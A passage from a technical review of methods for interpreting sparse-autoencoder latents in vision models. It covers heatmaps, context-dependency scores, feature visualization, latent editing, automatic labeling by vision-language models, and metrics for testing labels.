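In their photograph of a rabbit, the activation map for such a latent covers much of the picture but leaves out the rabbit. The masking map highlights the rabbit, because the activation disappears when the rabbit is hidden. Someone who saw only the activation map might name the latent "background" and expect it to fire on an empty field. The masking map alone might suggest the name "rabbit", which would predict the right photographs but the wrong patches. Fel and colleagues use both maps to interpret the latent as meaning that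 the object is in the image but not at this patch, a description that neither map supports by itself.

Attribution maps and activation maps show different things, so an attribution map doesn't simply correct an activation map. A name based on both is more specific than a name based on either one. Even together, the maps don't show which property of the highlighted region makes the latent fire, as with the overlapping latents that Gu and colleagues describe.

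### Latents that depend on the rest of the image

Attribution takes at least one extra backward pass per activation, and masking takes many forward passes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) propose a less compute-intensive way to find latents for which context affects where they fire. They enlarge a photograph slightly and cut out two overlapping crops, one shifted one patch down and one patch to the right. On a 14 by 14 grid, the crops share a 13 by 13 block of patches with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the positions of these patches and in the strip of image along the border. A latent that responds to what is in a patch should fire on the same content in both crops.

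For each latent, they take the five images that activate it most strongly and scale the activations in the shared block to sum to 1. They then calculate the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the smallest average distance the activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other. To get the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), they divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared block and average over the five images. They class latents with low scores as local and those with high scores as global.

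| CLIP model | CDS cut-off | Cut-off in patches | Global latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 7,247 of 24,576 (29%) |
| L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 4,881 of 32,768 (15%) |
| L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.13 | 4.2 | 10,445 of 32,768 (32%) |

Ro and colleagues chose each cut-off by looking for a gap between peaks in the distribution of scores, so the percentages depend partly on their judgment. The 15% for L/14 is close to the 14% that Han and colleagues found at layer 22 of a CLIP model of the same design. But the studies used different SAEs, layers and criteria, so the match may be a coincidence.

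The global latents fire mainly on outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large values. In the B/16 model, the latents' average activation was 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on the others. Earlier research found that outlier tokens tend to appear in plain background areas, where they lose detail about their own patch and store information about the whole image. This may explain why a latent like "Despair" can peak on an empty floor, because the model could be using that token to store information from elsewhere. Han and colleagues didn't check whether the floor token was an outlier.

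Ro and colleagues then removed each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained simple classifiers on what was left. In B/16, removing the local latents reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and a score for labeling image regions from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the global latents slightly improved both. This fits the idea that local latents carry spatial detail, but they also make up 68–85% of the dictionaries, and removing more latents would probably do more damage whatever they encode. Removing random groups of the same size would have tested this. In the 336-pixel model, however, removing the local latents raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%.

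A low CDS also doesn't prove that a latent relies on local evidence. An "Elsewhere" latent that fires steadily on the grass around a rabbit would probably score low, because the grass and the rabbit move together when the crop shifts. Yet its activation depends on the rabbit, which is outside the patches where it fires. The CDS measures how stable a latent's location is, which is only indirect evidence of how much of the image it draws on.

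### When the map is diffuse

A latent with a diffuse heatmap may respond to a jumble of unrelated things, or it may represent a property of the whole scene. Ro and colleagues found both kinds among their global latents. In the examples they show, the top images for global latents were generally less alike than those for local latents, but some global latents still had broadly related top images.

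The clearest examples of scene-level concepts come from latents with no location. The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied has four register tokens, extra vectors that, like the CLS token, don't belong to any patch. Hundreds of latents fired only on registers, so an activation map over the patches would be blank for them. The ones they examined seemed to represent properties such as motion blur, lighting and artistic style. Kim and colleagues describe a CLS latent for green images, whose attribution map covers green areas across the whole scene.

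Attribution can also help explain scattered activations. Kim and colleagues describe a latent that fires at seemingly arbitrary places in its top images. The attribution maps highlight three round objects in the first image, two dogs and a person in the second, and the digit 3 on a ball in the third, so the researchers interpret the latent as representing "three". This reading of the three images is convincing, but they chose the example to illustrate the method. A stronger test would be to add or remove an object and see whether the activation falls.

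A concentrated heatmap also doesn't guarantee that a latent represents a visual concept. Fel and colleagues found latents that always fire in the same part of the image, such as the left side or the bottom, whatever the picture shows. Anyone could predict where such a latent will fire, but its top images might have nothing in common.

A diffuse heatmap is therefore a reason to look for a property of the whole scene before calling the latent uninterpretable. Some studies exclude such latents before people examine them. Colin and colleagues found that models with more concentrated heatmaps did better in human tests, but they used SAEs trained only on patch tokens, so the SAEs couldn't contain register latents, and they left out the latents that fired most widely. They would probably have excluded a latent that represented daylight and fired across most of every outdoor photograph.

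## Do synthetic or edited images explain a latent better than photographs?

A photograph shows many things at once, so a latent can have several plausible names even with a clear grid of top-activating images and an accurate heatmap. Researchers have tried to narrow down the names by making new images. Feature visualization synthesizes an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. A more recent method changes one latent in the model's representation of a real photograph, then converts the result back into an image.

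### Synthesizing an image from noise

Feature visualization usually starts with random noise. The software runs the image through the model, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. It repeats this for hundreds of steps. In the general form that Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, describe, the software looks for

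$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for unrealistic images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For a patch latent, a(x) could be the activation pooled over patches.

Without the penalty, the result usually looks like noise to a person, even though the unit fires strongly on it. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 adjustable values, and a network can respond to many tiny, coordinated changes in them that form no recognizable pattern. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) even uses this kind of optimization to produce adversarial examples, images designed to make a model fail.

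Regularization methods steer the search towards images people can read. Some penalize fine detail. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image at every step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third approach searches only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but Fel and colleagues warn that we then can't separate the contribution of the model under study from the generator's.

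### Fixing the frequency spectrum

Their own method, magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), does not use a generator. It relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks).

The standard visualization method, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, adjusts both. Fel and colleagues found that on a vision transformer it produces images with much more high-frequency content than photographs have. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over ImageNet and adjusts only the phases:

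$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right]$$

The fixed magnitudes are r, the phases are φ, and the inverse transform F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. At each step, τ takes a random crop of the image and adds some noise. The method no longer needs a penalty term, because every image it can produce has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph. Fixing the magnitudes makes objects only slightly harder to recognize, since people rely mostly on phase to recognize them.

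But the constraint limits what the image can show. The previous section described DINOv2 latents that seem to represent motion blur. A blurred photograph has unusually weak high frequencies, so MACO can't produce one. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization may sometimes need to depart from the natural spectrum, for instance to reveal that a model relies on something spurious. When they left out the random crops and the noise, the average output of the target units rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less similar to photographs. So a MACO image shows something that activates the unit and that a person can interpret, but other images may activate it more.

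Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people. Each participant saw visualizations of a unit, then two copies of a photograph with a different part covered in each, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. People who saw MACO images did better than people who saw images from the 2017 method. The 2017 group did not do significantly better than people who saw no visualization. The vision transformer was harder to interpret than the two convolutional networks. But the units all came from the models' output layers, where each unit stands for a known category such as "white shark", and no group saw real photographs as the explanation.

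### Photographs in the two-choice task

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had already compared the 2017 method with photographs. They studied feature maps in Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A feature map is a unit that applies the same pattern detector across the whole image.

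In each trial of their two-choice task, a participant saw reference images for one feature map. In the main version, nine references activated it very strongly and nine very weakly. The references were either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the feature map's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

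| Reference images | Participants | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 23 | 65% | 73% |

Synthetic images helped, since people who saw no reference images scored close to chance. But photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more confident. Prior experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

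Borowski and colleagues argue that explanations should be tested on photographs because researchers mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, even though this might seem to unfairly favor photographs as explanations. I see no reason to reject this argument for latents, since a name for a latent is normally a claim about photographs too.

The test photographs came from the extremes of each feature map's range, so the accuracies are closer to an upper bound than to typical performance. Colin and colleagues later showed that people can beat chance by ruling out the wrong photograph without understanding the unit. Weakly activating reference images probably make this easier, and may help more when they are photographs than when they are synthetic. But people also did better with photographs when they saw only a single strongly activating image, so this can't explain the whole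 difference.

Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen feature maps with ones picked for looking interpretable. The hand-picked ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison had few participants and covered units from only one network, so it is weak evidence that hand-picking is harmless.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a similar task on nine models with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in every model where the researchers tested both. They showed no synthetic images for vision transformers, the models most vision SAEs are trained on, because they found no generally accepted way to make such images.

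### Visualizations unrelated to normal behaviour

A synthetic image can also be misleading in a way that is hard to notice. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's visualization has nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs. In one example, they started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and combined the three into a new unit:

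$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

The constant k is very large. On a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and the software produces an image of a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, they could swap the visualizations arbitrarily, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

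Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so the method adds components that are inactive in the normal range and dominate the unit's response above it. With these components added, all 512 units in one layer of another network had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Few researchers need to worry about a tampered model, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception V1. For output units, whose categories are known, they checked whether a synthetic image for a category activated the same units in earlier layers as photographs of that category. Through the first two thirds of the network, its activations were about as different from those of the photographs as activations for unrelated categories were. They became more similar only in the last third. The synthetic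 image therefore strongly activates the output unit largely through different units in earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing only a function's highest and lowest points doesn't, in general, guarantee better predictions of its other values than guessing the middle of the range. Any unit could share its two extreme images with another unit that behaves very differently in between. Visualizations can still be useful on average, as the 82% in the two-choice task shows. Photographs call for similar caution, since the top 16 images for the zebra latent didn't determine what the other 484 showed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs.

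### The missing test on latents

All of these experiments used ordinary network units, which are often polysemantic. A synthetic image generated for such a unit may show only one of its concepts or blend several. Feature visualization might therefore work better on latents, if they respond to fewer concepts, but no published experiment appears to test this.

Colin and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They gave participants a synthetic MACO image for each latent, but always together with nine photographs and their heatmaps, so the results can't show whether the MACO image helped. Hiding the MACO image from half of the participants would test this. If that half did just as well as the others, the photographs and heatmaps would be enough.

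Researchers could also run two checks without participants. The first would compare the latent's activation on the synthetic image with its highest activation on any photograph. A much larger value on the synthetic image would mean that the image pushes the latent beyond its normal range. The second would adapt the test by Geirhos and colleagues to check whether the synthetic image activates the same other latents as the top photographs do.

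### Editing one latent and decoding the result

Gu and colleagues start with a photograph that activates a latent, rather than synthesizing an image from noise. Their method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention, shows how the photograph would look if the latent were weaker or stronger. They used it on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two recent vision transformers.

The obvious approach would be to change the latent's activation and use the SAE's reconstruction of each patch token. But the reconstruction is imperfect, and its errors would get mixed up with the change. Gu and colleagues instead keep the original token x_p at each patch p and add only the change due to latent k:

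$$x_p' = x_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, d_k$$

Here z_{p,k} is the latent's activation at the patch, d_k is its direction in the dictionary, and γ is the scaling factor. If the activation is 6, then γ = 0 subtracts 6d_k and removes the latent's contribution, γ = 1 changes nothing, and γ = 2 adds another 6d_k. The change is zero wherever the latent doesn't fire, so the method can strengthen or weaken something in a photograph but can't add it to one that lacks it.

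The edit changes only the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the latent's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The edited tokens pass through the last layer of the vision model, and then a separate network, called a decoder, turns the resulting patch tokens back into pixels. The viewer compares versions of the image with the latent reduced and increased.

Editing images by scaling a latent can distinguish latents that photographs can't. For example, one latent may represent whether a pattern is present on a bird, and another how dense the pattern is. If both have the same activation at every patch of every image, their top images and activation maps will be identical. But their directions d_k can still differ, so scaling the first latent can make the pattern appear or fade, while scaling the second can change its density.

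In another example, the top images suggested that a latent represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird being in flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the latent, the tail became whiter, which supports the colour interpretation.

Like the "pencil" experiment in the first section, these edits show the direction a latent adds, not what makes it fire. They can suggest which photographs activate the latent, but that hypothesis still needs testing on new photographs.

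### Do edits help predict activations?

For each combination of vision model and dataset, Gu and colleagues ran such a test on 1,000 latents that passed the filtering described earlier. For each latent, they chose five pairs of photographs that the vision model represents as more similar than 99% of random pairs. Within each pair, the latent's activation on one photograph was less than 15% of its activation on the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can read images, saw evidence about the latent and had to pick the photograph with the higher activation. Chance is again 50%.

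The text condition used a one-sentence description that the same language model had written from the top images. The table gives the accuracies in percent. NABirds, like CUB, is a collection of bird photographs.

| Dataset and model | Text | Top images | Top + edits | Top + low-activating | All three kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
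| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding edits to the top images raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, while adding low-activating photographs raised it by 5.0. The low-activating photographs helped more than the edits in all eight rows. Edits still added about one point on average when the judge already had both top and low-activating photographs.

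With 5,000 pairs per row, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so some of the individual gains from edits could be noise. But edits helped in all six rows for birds and cars, with or without the low-activating photographs, so they probably have a small real benefit. That benefit is small compared with other sources of variation, since accuracy with top images alone was 70.6% in one smaller test and 63.4% in another, each with 200 latents from NABirds and DINOv3.

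The low-activating photographs probably help because they rule out names that are too broad. These latents fire rarely, so the photographs with the lowest activation presumably don't activate them at all. In a bird dataset, such a photograph still shows feathers, a beak and perhaps a branch, so the judge can infer that none of these is enough to activate the latent. In ImageNet, it might show a teapot, which rules out much less. This would explain why the gain was 6 to 7 points for birds but only about 2 for ImageNet.

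On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding edited images to the top images alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, and adding them to both kinds of photograph lowered it by 0.7. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the task easier without edits, which could explain a smaller gain but not a loss. The edited images may have distracted the judge from a concept that was already clear, or the edits may have been less accurate on ImageNet's more varied scenes.

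The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the edits' content from the effect of giving the judge more images. A good control would be to show the judge edits made for a different latent that fires in the same photographs. If these helped just as much, the judge would not be learning anything specific to the original latent from its edits.

Better predictions may not lead to a better name, either. In one of the smaller tests, Gu and colleagues compared judges that saw the images with judges that saw only a sentence written from them. Adding edits to both kinds of photograph raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% for judges that saw the images, but accuracy barely changed for judges that saw only the sentence, going from 67.3% to 67.1%. The judges that saw the images may be matching visual details that don't fit into a short description.

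### What the decoder adds

The decoder has learned to produce convincing pictures, so it may fill in details that the latent doesn't represent. For example, if white tails usually appear on flying birds in its training images, the decoder might spread the wings slightly when it whitens the tail. Fel and colleagues raise the same problem about generative models in feature visualization. Gu and colleagues partly control for it by comparing each edited image with the decoder's reconstruction of the unedited photograph. This removes distortions that appear in every reconstruction, but not those caused by the edit.

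As a round-trip check, they also fed each edited image back into the vision model and SAE and measured the latent again. For patch latents, the activation moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, the edit either didn't change the activation or moved it the wrong way, so a name based on that image would be doubtful.

The results were better for CLS latents, at 87.0%, although these need a more indirect method because the decoder accepts only patch tokens. Gu and colleagues calculate which patch latents most influence the CLS latent in a given photograph, then change the patch tokens along the combined direction of those latents. They compared this with following the gradient, which changes the patch tokens in whatever way most increases the CLS latent. At one strength, following the gradient raised the latent's activation by 342.5 inside the model, but after decoding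 and re-encoding, the activation was 18.5 lower than for the unedited reconstruction. Combining 256 patch latents raised the activation by 99.8 inside the model and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding. An edit's effect inside the model can therefore be very different from its effect in the decoded image, even in sign.

The patch latent that most influenced several of the CLS latents was an "Elsewhere" latent, which fires around an object instead of on it. Editing it alone changed nearly the whole image. Someone who saw only that edit would have trouble finding the right name.

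A person can also misinterpret an edit that passes the round-trip check. If the decoder whitens the tail and spreads the wings, either change may have raised the latent's activation. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) avoids using an image decoder by having a language model describe the effect of strengthening a latent, but the language model may add details of its own. A more independent test would use an image editor unrelated to the vision model to change only the tail's colour in a real photograph, then measure whether the latent responds. Klotz and colleagues built image pairs of this kind, each differing in one annotated attribute.

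## Can a vision-language model name a latent, and how can the name be tested?

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect individually, so researchers often label them automatically. They usually show a latent's top-activating images to a vision-language model, a language model that can also read images, and ask for a short description. The model will usually write something fluent whether or not the latent represents a concept, so the label still needs testing. The common tests differ in which mistakes they can detect.

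### Word lists and trained captioners

Early methods labeled ordinary neurons. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to score how well each of the 20,000 most common English words fits each image in a collection. It records a neuron's average activation on the same images, then picks the word whose scores best match the activations. One of the matching rules the researchers tried gives word t a score for neuron k of

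$$\mathrm{sim}(t,k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

B_k is the set of images that activate the neuron most. The first term is high when the word fits those images, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost any image. The version that worked best lets images belong to B_k to different degrees.

Oikarinen and Weng found the chosen word a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. But a single word can't express a combination such as spilled pills and a frowning face, and the method can only return words on the list. Using the method on an SAE trained on CLIP would also be somewhat circular, because the latent and the assessment of what the images show would both come from CLIP.

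MILAN, another method from 2022, uses a captioning model to write free-form descriptions of new neurons. The model is trained on human descriptions of the images that most activated a set of other neurons. MILAN needs no word list, but it depends on these specially collected descriptions and may do badly on images unlike the ones they cover. General vision-language models have largely replaced both methods because they can write open-ended descriptions without a word list or special training.

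Fixed vocabularies are still useful when the categories form a hierarchy. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, listed the ImageNet categories that activate each latent and found the narrowest category in WordNet, a database of word meanings, that includes them all. They then calculated what share of that category's ImageNet members activate the latent. In one layer of DINOv2, 90 latents fired on every member of a broader category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. However, one odd member can make the label too broad to be useful. If a whale latent also fires on speedboats, the narrowest shared category may be "object".

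### Showing the top images to a language model

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, compared several ways of labeling latents with a vision-language model. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and had each model label the latents of its own encoder. In the standard method, the model receives the five images that activate a latent most strongly and writes one sentence about what they share. The researchers either covered the patches where the latent doesn't fire or overlaid a heatmap of its activation.

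A heatmap leaves the rest of the photograph visible, which can mislead the model. For one latent, the model produced the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", although a different method pointed to the branches alone. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 latents for which the two methods differed most on a test of location. With heatmaps, InternVL3 produced a label about an animal for 42% of these latents, even though the other method described a background. With covered patches, it did so for only 6%. These latents are extreme cases, so the percentages don't show how often such mistakes happen across the dictionary.

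Covering every patch where a latent doesn't fire can cause the opposite problem. If the latent fires away from its cause, as "Despair" did, the covering may hide that cause. For "Despair", the vision-language model would then have to describe the floor.

### Describing a steered blank image

The other method, steering, needs no photographs. Ferrando and colleagues give the model a plain white image and add the latent's direction to the vector at every patch p:

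$$x_p' = x_p + \alpha d_k$$

The constant α sets the strength. The model then generates a description. For the branch latent, it described a dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries. The input contained no bird that could have drawn the description away from the branches, but the berries weren't in the input either.

Like the edits in the previous section, steering doesn't show what makes the latent fire. The language model can also describe things that aren't there. When Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the white image without adding any direction, the two smaller versions correctly described a blank image, but the largest described a stylized bird in flight. This is worrying because steering labels generally improved with the size of the language model, and the largest version wrote the best ones.

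Ferrando and colleagues also combined the two methods by adding the latent's direction while the model processed the top images. For the branch latent, this produced the label "Flowering tree branch". They found that when the labels from photographs and steering had similar meanings, the photograph label tended to do better on tests with generated images. Since the two methods make different mistakes, their agreement is some evidence for a label, though the same language model generated both labels.

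### How well "zebra" describes the zebra latent

To test a label, we can treat it as a prediction that the latent fires on the images that fit the label and on no others. Precision is the share of images fitting the label on which the latent fires. Recall is the share of the latent's activating images that fit the label. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

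The invented zebra latent fires on 500 of 50,000 photographs, including 192 of the 240 that show zebras. The label "zebra" therefore has a precision of 192/240 = 0.80, a recall of 192/500 = 0.38 and an F1 of 0.52. (A researcher who treats the latent as a zebra detector would swap the names of precision and recall, but F1 would be the same.)

Now suppose we test the label on the 16 top images and 16 random ones. All the top images show zebras, so the label is right about them. A random photograph contradicts the label only if it shows a zebra but doesn't activate the latent, or activates the latent but doesn't show a zebra. Only 356 photographs in the collection, or 0.7%, do either. The label's expected accuracy on the test is therefore 99.6%, and it would make no mistakes about nine times out of ten. Its accuracy is this high because the test uses only the images that activate the latent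 most and random images, almost all of which have nothing to do with the latent.

Accuracy over the whole collection is no better. The label "zebra" correctly predicts whether the latent is active for 99.3% of the photographs, but a label that fits no photograph would score 99.0%, because the latent is inactive on 99% of them.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a simple example to show why precision and recall are both needed. A neuron fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet", but "animal" also gets perfect recall because every activating image shows an animal, and "dog" gets perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog.

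They turned this into two checks on measures of label quality. The Missing Labels Test starts with the set of images that fit a correct label and randomly removes half of them, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test marks additional images as fitting, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows the results of similar changes to the zebra label. "Top-versus-random" is the expected accuracy on the 32-image test.

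| Images the label fits | Precision | Recall | F1 | Top-versus-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 zebra photographs | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 99.6% |
| A random half of them | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 74.6% |
| All 240 and 240 random others | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 99.4% |

Precision does not detect the first change, and recall does not detect the second. The result of the top-versus-random test barely changes even though half of the images fitting the label are now wrong. Of these measures, only F1 falls clearly both times. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and five passed both checks: F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable. The common practice of showing people highly activating images and asking them whether the label fits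 failed because it measures only recall.

Calculating F1 requires knowing which of the 50,000 photographs fit the label. A vision-language model could judge them, but when a concept is rare, even a small error rate can distort F1. Suppose the judge recognizes every zebra but mistakes 1% of the other photographs for zebras. It would add about 498 false zebras to the 240 real ones, and the measured F1 would fall from 0.52 to 0.32, even though neither the latent nor the label had changed. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions, especially the positive ones.

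### Generating images from the label

Another way to test a label is to make new images that fit it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give the label to a text-to-image model, which typically generates 50 pictures. They run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the vision model and compare the activations. Their main score, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen control photograph:

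$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j]$$

Here a_i is the activation on control photograph i, b_j is the activation on generated picture j, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A second score, the mean activation difference, is the gap between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

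Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy for neurons, and using it on latents requires deciding how to count ties. A latent's activation is exactly zero on most photographs, so many comparisons are between two zeros. If the latent responds to generated zebras as it does to photographed ones, the zebra label gets an AUC of 0.80 under the formula above and 0.90 under the usual convention of counting ties as half.

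To validate CoSy, Kopf and colleagues used output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Across four models, average AUCs were 0.98 to 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen ones. CoSy can clearly reject an unrelated label, but this validation doesn't test whether it can separate "zebra" from "striped animal". The AUC can also fail to penalize labels that are too narrow. If a label covers only half the kinds of thing that activate a latent, the pictures generated from it could still all activate the latent strongly and give a perfect score. In the zebra case, removing a random half of the fitting images leaves the AUC at 0.90.

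Kopf and colleagues also used CoSy to compare labeling methods. On 50 neurons near the end of a vision transformer, labels from MILAN had an average AUC of 0.53 and those from CLIP-Dissect had 0.78. INVERT reached 0.89, but it chooses labels by maximizing AUC on real photographs, which probably gives it an advantage. MILAN often produced labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing". These may be poor descriptions, but a text-to-image model would also struggle to draw them, so the generator can also cause a low score. A similar concern applies to methods such as *LINE* (2026) that generate images of concepts while searching for a label, because they may find labels that suit generated images especially well.

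The generator also adds context. If it usually places zebras on dry grassland, a latent for dry grassland will fire on most of its zebra pictures. Generating zebras in a car park, and grassland without zebras, would help show whether the latent responds to the animal or the background.

Ferrando and colleagues used a version of this test to compare their labels for SAE latents. They generated images from each label and calculated the AUC against random ImageNet photographs.

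| Encoder and layer | Steering | Top images, patches covered | Top images, heatmap | Heatmap and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering does worst by itself but improves the labels when combined with photographs. Heatmaps do better than covered patches in every row, even though the birds were misleading.

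Labels from covered patches score higher on a test of location, however. Ferrando and colleagues had a segmentation model outline the parts of each top image that fit the label, then compared them with the patches where the latent fired. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area common to both regions divided by the total area they cover. For the middle layer of Gemma 3, labels from covered patches had an average IoU of 0.211, compared with 0.198 for labels from heatmaps, and the order was the same in the other two encoder layers. A label that names only what is in the active patches probably fits those patches better, while pictures generated from a label that describes the surrounding scene may activate the latent more.

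The researchers also checked what scores meaningless labels would get. For 1,000 latents, they replaced each latent's direction with a random one of the same length and had the model describe the steered white image as before.

| Direction added to the white image | AUC | IoU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent's own | 0.691 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Random | 0.439 | 0.149 | 0.179 |

The CLIP score uses CLIP to measure how similar the label is to the active parts of the top images. It hardly separates real labels from random ones, so a small difference in CLIP score between two labeling methods is weak evidence that one is better. The IoU does somewhat better, but a label from a random direction still scores nearly three quarters as high as a real one. The AUC separates them most clearly, although labels from random directions score slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

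These controls matter when researchers use scores to count interpretable latents. Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of three labels for each latent and kept those with an IoU of at least 0.2 and enough activation on generated images. About 5,000 of the 7,690 latents that ever fired passed. But the IoU cut-off isn't far above the average for random directions, and they used the same scores to choose the labels and to filter the latents. Probably fewer than 5,000 latents have an accurate label.

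### Predicting how strongly each patch fires

Precision and recall treat a latent as either on or off. The autointerpretability score (AIS) tests whether a label can predict how strongly the latent fires. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method for language models in 2023, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to vision SAEs.

They first divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid. LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, writes a short caption for each of the 16 squares, describing its textures, shapes and colours. The latent's activation in each square becomes a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest value for that latent. Then a language model from Google's Gemma family does two separate jobs:

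1. As the explainer, it reads the captions and activations for five top-activating images and writes one sentence about what makes the latent fire.
2. As the simulator, it reads that sentence and the captions for five other top-activating images and five random ones, but not their activations. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each square.

The AIS is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations a_i and the predictions â_i over the 160 squares:

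$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A perfect score is 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Differences in scale don't affect the correlation. The latent that Gemma labeled as green vegetation had an AIS of 0.76, even though several squares had an actual activation of 5 and a prediction of 9.

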